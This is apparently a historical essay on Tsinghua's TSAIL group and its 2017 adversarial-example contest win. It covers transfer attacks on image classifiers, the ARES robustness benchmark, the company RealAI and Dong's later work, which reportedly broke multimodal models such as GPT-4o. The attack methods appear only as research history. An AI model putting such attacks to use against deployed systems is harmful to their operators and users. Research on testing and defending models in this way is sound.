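The group probably received its five national grants before the contest. In the foundation's usual numbering, the second and third characters give the year of approval, which is 13 for one grant, 15 for another and 16 for the other three. How much of the money was for adversarial examples can't be determined from the grant numbers. In the 2019 version of the August paper, Dong, Bao and colleagues also list a state key laboratory and a national laboratory at Tsinghua among their affiliations.

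The American companies' ties to the team went beyond sponsorship. Li, who co-wrote Dong's momentum paper, worked at Intel Labs China. Seven of the eight surrogates in TSAIL's non-targeted entry were versions of Google's Inception classifiers. The team later wrote its part of the contest report alongside the Google Brain organizers.

The other leading teams also had ties to more than one country. Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research USA, the American laboratory of a Chinese company, was on the runner-up defense team with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Snap. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, worked in Sweden for Sony, a Japanese company. The competition was between small teams that shared public classifiers, rather than between nations, and companies from several countries employed or funded the teams' members.

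### Another win in 2018

TSAIL won a second adversarial contest, the CAAD CTF, at DEF CON 2018, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In a CTF, or "capture the flag" contest, teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. Six teams took part by invitation in the contest, which is described in an article on Alibaba Cloud's website. Pang was one of TSAIL's two representatives, and Dong was another key member of the team.

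Organizers matched the teams at random and gave them images to alter. Each team had to make its opponent's classifier return a chosen label, without seeing the classifier or sending it test images. In 2017, TSAIL had observed no transfer for this kind of attack. In 2018, the team again combined momentum with several surrogates, including Inception v4, a ResNet and a DenseNet. The article does not give success rates, and TSAIL could have won with a low rate if the other five teams did worse, so the result is not evidence that targeted attacks had begun to transfer well.

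For defense, the article describes two of the group's methods and does not mention the denoiser, which outside researchers had broken that spring. One was the detection method from June 2017. The other was the Max-Mahalanobis network, which trains a classifier to arrange its internal responses in clusters, one for each category, with the cluster centers μ as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_L}\ \min_{i \neq j}\ \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$$

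The centers have to stay within a fixed distance of the origin, or they could move apart without limit. For three categories, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. On a circle of radius 1, this puts every pair of centers about 1.73 apart. If two centers were only 60 degrees apart, the distance between them would be 1, and an attacker could move an image from one category to the other with a smaller change in the responses.

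One of the two defenses therefore came from research that predates the 2017 win. TSAIL might have entered the 2018 event with the same detector even if it had lost in 2017, although winning probably helped it get invited.

According to the article, team members also won first prize in Kaggle's 2017 Data Science Bowl, worth $500,000, and came first in two other contests, one for captioning images in Chinese and one for programs that play a shooting game. This record suggests that the group was good at contests in general, which may explain the adversarial win as much as special expertise does.

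TSAIL did not dominate the field after 2017. Other teams won the non-targeted and defense tracks of the main CAAD 2018 contest. At the Adversarial Vision Challenge that year, Degurechaff, a two-person Chinese team, came fourth in both attack tracks and was apparently the only team from China to reach the top five in both.

### From entrants to organizers

By 2021, members of the group were running contests with the Chinese internet company Alibaba. In one of them, attackers had full access to the defenses, whereas the defense the group won with in 2017 had relied on attackers not knowing about it. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), a paper by a team that entered, calls the contest the "White-box Adversarial Attacks on Defense Models" competition and names Alibaba and Tsinghua as its hosts.

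The team entered the paper's attack, A³, which was designed to give reliable results with less computation than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defenses. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 65.78%. A³ reduced it by another 0.09 percentage points, using about one-eleventh as many forward passes through the network and one-sixth as many backward passes. These are the team's own measurements. Attacks that need less computation let researchers test more defenses, and this contest encouraged entrants to work on tools for doing so.

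A second contest dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change. Its organizers and participants wrote the report *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) together, as Google Brain and the leading teams had done four years earlier. The report lists Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu at Tsinghua, but not Liao, Liang or Hu. Dong, Pang and Zhu were also the only members of the 2017 team who had published on adversarial examples before they won. This suggests that they were continuing an existing research program rather than one the win created, though a single report does not cover everything the other members did.

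### ARES: measuring robustness at every budget

The group also built a benchmark and software library called ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced it and reported tests of 16 defense models against 15 attacks, using two image datasets.

Its main idea was to replace a single accuracy figure with curves. One curve shows a classifier's accuracy at every perturbation budget, which requires finding the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each image. Some attacks look for the smallest change directly. For an attack like MI-FGSM, which needs a fixed budget, the benchmark uses a binary search. If the attack succeeds at 16 and fails at 8, the program tries 12, and it keeps halving the interval in this way. If εᵢ is the result for image *i*, accuracy at budget ε is

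$$\text{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,\varepsilon_i > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five images without any attack, and the smallest budgets at which the attack fools it on the other four are 3, 6, 10 and 20. The classifier's accuracy is then 80% on clean images, 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8, 20% at 16 and zero at 32. A researcher who tested only at 4 would get a very different impression of the model from one who tested only at 16.

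The search works best if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perfect attack would, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. But real attacks can succeed at a smaller budget and fail at a larger one, as FGSM did in the momentum paper's experiments.

The 2017 contest shows why such curves are useful. TSAIL's defense did very well at budgets up to 16 but failed almost completely when Xie and colleagues tested it at 32. The two tests used different attacks and scoring rules, so their results don't belong on the same curve, but testing the defense over a wider range of budgets might have revealed the problem sooner.

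The group extended the work as ARES-Bench in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). The group argued that new models had made older benchmark results outdated and that most benchmarks measured only adversarial robustness. ARES-Bench therefore added seven image collections that differ from the training data for reasons other than adversarial perturbation, four from real sources and three produced artificially. A classifier that resists adversarial perturbations may still fail on unusual but unaltered photographs.

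*RoBIC* (2021) cites ARES as an example of existing benchmarks but presents its own, arguing that the existing ones could not handle large datasets such as ImageNet. By Tsinghua's own account, ARES is the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. It is a clearer sign of lasting influence than a contest medal because other groups have had to take a position on it.

### RealAI

RealAI, a company in Beijing that sells AI security products, started in July 2018, nine months after the contest's deadline. *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), on the investment news site 投中网, traces the company to Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and does not mention the contest. RealAI is listed beside Tsinghua among the affiliations on the 2021 contest report, which shows that the company had a working link to the group.

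Some of RealAI's products are close to the subject of the contest. *RealAI*, an entry in the company database Craft, lists security testing for AI systems and an "AI firewall", along with tools for detecting fake content, controlling financial risk and managing industrial equipment. Sun (2024) reports in *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* that the company released RealBelieve in June 2024. It checks faces in video streams and warns users when they may be looking at AI-generated content. The claim to be first is promotional, but the product shows how far the business had moved from pixel changes that fool ImageNet classifiers.

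RealAI's investors include private and state-backed funds. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined a financing round in April 2024 (Notrice, 2024, *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*). In July 2026, the company announced two further rounds worth several hundred million yuan in total. The investors included a fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. RealAI planned to spend most of the money on secure large language models.

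By then the contest was nearly nine years old, and investors had more recent reasons to pay for AI security. The win could have helped RealAI more in its first year, when it had little else to show customers, but the available accounts of the company's origin credit the university institute.

### Dong's later work on AI safety

Dong stayed at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate and became an assistant professor in its new College of AI in February 2025. His research has moved from image classifiers to large models. Tsinghua groups his work into attacks, defenses and benchmarks, the same areas TSAIL worked in after the contest.

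The university puts the momentum attack first among his achievements, with more than 3,600 citations. It also says that platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM include the attack, and the contents of CleverHans and IBM's toolbox largely support this. There is less outside support for the university's claims that this line of work was the first to break commercial models that process both images and text, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and that OpenAI used it to test the robustness of o1.

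On the defensive side, Dong helped develop a method that uses a diffusion model itself as the classifier, unlike DiffPure. He also worked on a method that uses extra computation when language models answer, to make them safer. Tsinghua reports that this method was applied to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but this may mean only that the researchers tried it on the public model, not that DeepSeek adopted it.

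His newer benchmarks include MultiTrust, which tests the trustworthiness of models that handle several types of data, and T2VSafetyBench, which tests the safety of text-to-video models. He has also organized a public contest, the "AI Security Challenger Program", using the group's testing platforms. The university's account of his career lists his posts, main papers and benchmarks, but not the 2017 victory.

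### Chinese institutions beyond Tsinghua

TSAIL's first place in all three tracks stood out because Chinese universities still had a small presence at the conference that hosted the contest. *NIPS 2017今天开启议程,谷歌科学家竟然组团去了450人,还都不是去玩的!* (camel, 2017), a report for the technology site Leiphone, counted 19 papers from Chinese universities among the 678 accepted, or 2.8%. Google had 45, and Carnegie Mellon had 32.

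Another Chinese team did well that year. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2017* lists a team from Megvii, a Beijing company known for face recognition, in second place in a different contest at the conference, where entrants taught a simulated body to run. That contest did not involve adversarial examples, so the result suggests that Chinese teams were becoming competitive in machine learning more broadly.

The affiliations on the two contest reports give a rough picture of who took part in such work in 2017 and 2021.

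| | 2017 contest report | 2021 unrestricted-attack report |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions in China | Tsinghua | Alibaba, Tsinghua, RealAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Peking, Beijing Institute of Technology, Guangzhou, Beihang, Army Engineering University |
| Institutions elsewhere | Google Brain, Johns Hopkins, Baidu Research USA, Snap, Sony Mobile, Microsoft, Yale, Smule, Preferred Networks | Waterloo (Canada), KAIST (South Korea) |
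| Share in China | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 |

The count treats Yale's two departments as one institution and leaves out one independent researcher. It lists Baidu Research USA as American because of its location, and counting it as Chinese would raise the first share to 2 of 10. Much of the difference between the shares comes from the choice of contests, since an American company ran the first and Chinese organizations ran the second. The figures are therefore a poor measure of China's share of all research on transfer attacks, but they show that by 2021 at least eight Chinese institutions besides Tsinghua, including a military university, had people working on the problem.

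Chinese companies were also setting up their own laboratories. Tencent Zhuque Lab, founded in 2019, is part of the company's security department and studies attacks on AI systems. It describes its work as an extension of practical security research and now concentrates on language models and AI agents. With a large security department, Tencent had reasons to study such attacks whether or not a Chinese team had won the 2017 competition.

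### How much the win explains

The best evidence that the win had an effect concerns the momentum attack. Dong and his co-authors mentioned the victory in their paper's abstract, and the CleverHans developers mentioned it when they described the attack. The contest gave other researchers a reason to try a simple method from a new doctoral student, and a standard set of images and defenses to test it on. Still, researchers would probably have used the attack without the prize, though perhaps not as soon, because it worked well in independent tests and took only a few dozen lines of code.

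A wider effect on China is harder to establish. The Alibaba Cloud article calls the 2017 victory an important step for the robustness and security of AI models, but it does not identify anyone who entered the field because of it. The known histories of RealAI and Tencent's laboratory trace them to a university institute and a corporate security department, not to the competition. TSAIL's reputation may have helped bring about Alibaba's contests with Tsinghua, but by 2021 the group had also published its benchmark and won at DEF CON, so the contests can't be attributed to the 2017 victory alone.

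The group's earlier work is the best-supported rival explanation, because its papers predate the win. State funding probably came before it as well. General growth in Chinese machine learning is a plausible explanation but harder to measure here, since the Leiphone count covers only one year. The win could also have had an effect alongside that growth, by drawing students who were already entering machine learning toward adversarial examples.

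Cihang Xie, whose team came second in the defense track in 2017, went on to develop one of the most effective improvements to transfer attacks and the method behind the winning defense at CAAD 2018. His productive career in the field suggests that taking part in the contest, and having the skill to do well in it, mattered more than winning.
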